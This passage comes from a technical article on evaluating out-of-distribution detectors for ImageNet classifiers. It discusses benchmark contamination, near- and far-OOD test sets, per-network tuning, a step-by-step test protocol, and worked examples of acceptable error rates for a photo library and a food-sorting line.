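Contamination therefore probably didn't cause the positive correlations in the two earlier ImageNet studies, and may have weakened them. It may also explain some of V2's loss on SSB-hard. But it can't explain the loss on iNaturalist, which has almost no contamination. On that dataset, the MLS's FPR95 is more than twice as high for V2 as for the baseline.

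Bitterwolf and colleagues created the hand-checked NINCO set to address this problem. They also supplied 17 synthetic sets, including plain black, white and grey images like those from a covered lens or a broken camera. They suggest that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image. MSP rejected them all but accepted 60.5% of another synthetic set.

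The labels "near" and "far" are imprecise. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the field has no model-independent measure of nearness. They propose calling an image near-OOD if it looks similar to the training images but shows something else. A test set's difficulty also depends on the network. Researchers built ImageNet-O from images that fooled a ResNet-50, and every other model in the comparison by Galil and colleagues did better on it than ResNet-50. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a detector's measured performance changes with the benchmark.

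### Settings from another recipe

Many detectors have settings, such as ReAct's cap, that their developers chose on a V1-like network. V2's feature vectors are about a third as long as the baseline's, so a cap copied from V1 would probably clip far fewer values, and the resulting score would partly reflect the poor setting. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this by tuning the adjustable detectors separately for each network. For GEN, they tried exponents from 0.01 to 10 and class counts from 10 to 1,000.

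Some earlier studies tuned detectors on the test images, which makes the detectors look better than they are. OpenOOD instead reserves part of OpenImage-O for tuning, so the chosen settings may suit that collection better than a user's own images.

### A test protocol

The following procedure avoids most of these faults:

1. Run the old checkpoint first as a control, using its own preprocessing. For ResNet-50 V1, the results should match OpenOOD's published AUROCs, such as 76.46% on near-OOD and 89.57% on far-OOD images for the MLS. A clear difference points to an error in the code or data. For architectures without such a checkpoint, use the network currently in service.
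2. Use NINCO for near-OOD images, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O for far-OOD images, and the synthetic sets. Add unknown images from the intended application, and remove any that show a known class. Keep SSB-hard only for comparison with published results.
3. Include ID images as they will look in use. Zhang and colleagues found that detection became much harder when they added corrupted, redrawn and newly collected pictures of known classes to the ID images.
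4. Test several kinds of detector, and tune each one separately on each checkpoint. The tuning images should show different unknown classes from the test images.
5. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD set, and state that FPR95 means the share of OOD images accepted. For near-OOD images, also list the results by class. A ViT with the Mahalanobis score, the best combination on NINCO, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often mistaking them for sea lions.
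6. Compute AUROC separately for correctly and wrongly classified ID images. A large gap, like MSP's, shows that the score mixes up the network's own errors with unknown objects.
7. Choose the detector on the tuning images, then use the test images once for the final comparison.

On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network three times and found standard deviations below 0.3 points for MSP, MLS, energy, KNN and ASH. A one-point difference between checkpoints in these scores on that dataset is therefore probably more than training noise, but it may still be too small to matter in use.

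### What counts as acceptable

Whether a result is acceptable depends on how many unknown images the model receives and how serious each mistake is. Galil and colleagues suggest testing at medium difficulty for an entertainment application and at the hardest level for a medical one.

Suppose a photo library receives 10,000 pictures a day, 500 of them of unknown objects, and is choosing between ResNet-50 V1 with NNGuide and V2 with KNN. Their average FPR95s in the tests by Xiong and colleagues are 44.8% and 55.1%. If these figures are the share of OOD images accepted, V2 lets through about 50 more unknown pictures a day. Before any rejections, it also labels about 450 more of the known pictures correctly. V2 is the better choice unless accepting an unknown picture is about nine times as bad as mislabelling a known one. A library that can tolerate roughly 275 accepted unknowns a day could use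 V2.

A food-sorting line needs much stricter limits. Suppose 100,000 items pass each day, including 20 foreign objects, and an average of at most one foreign object a day may get through. Staff can recheck 2,000 items. The detector must then accept 98% of the familiar items and no more than 5% of the foreign ones. FPR95 is too lenient here because it allows the detector to reject 5% of the familiar items. Even with that allowance, ReAct on the baseline ResNet-50 accepted 16.75% of iNaturalist images, so a similar result on foreign objects would rule it out.

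To show with 95% confidence that a detector accepts fewer than 5% of foreign objects, the developer needs at least 59 independent examples, and the detector must reject them all. If it accepts one, the test needs more examples. They must also represent the objects that could reach the line, since a detector that rejects every metal bolt may still accept a piece of clear plastic.
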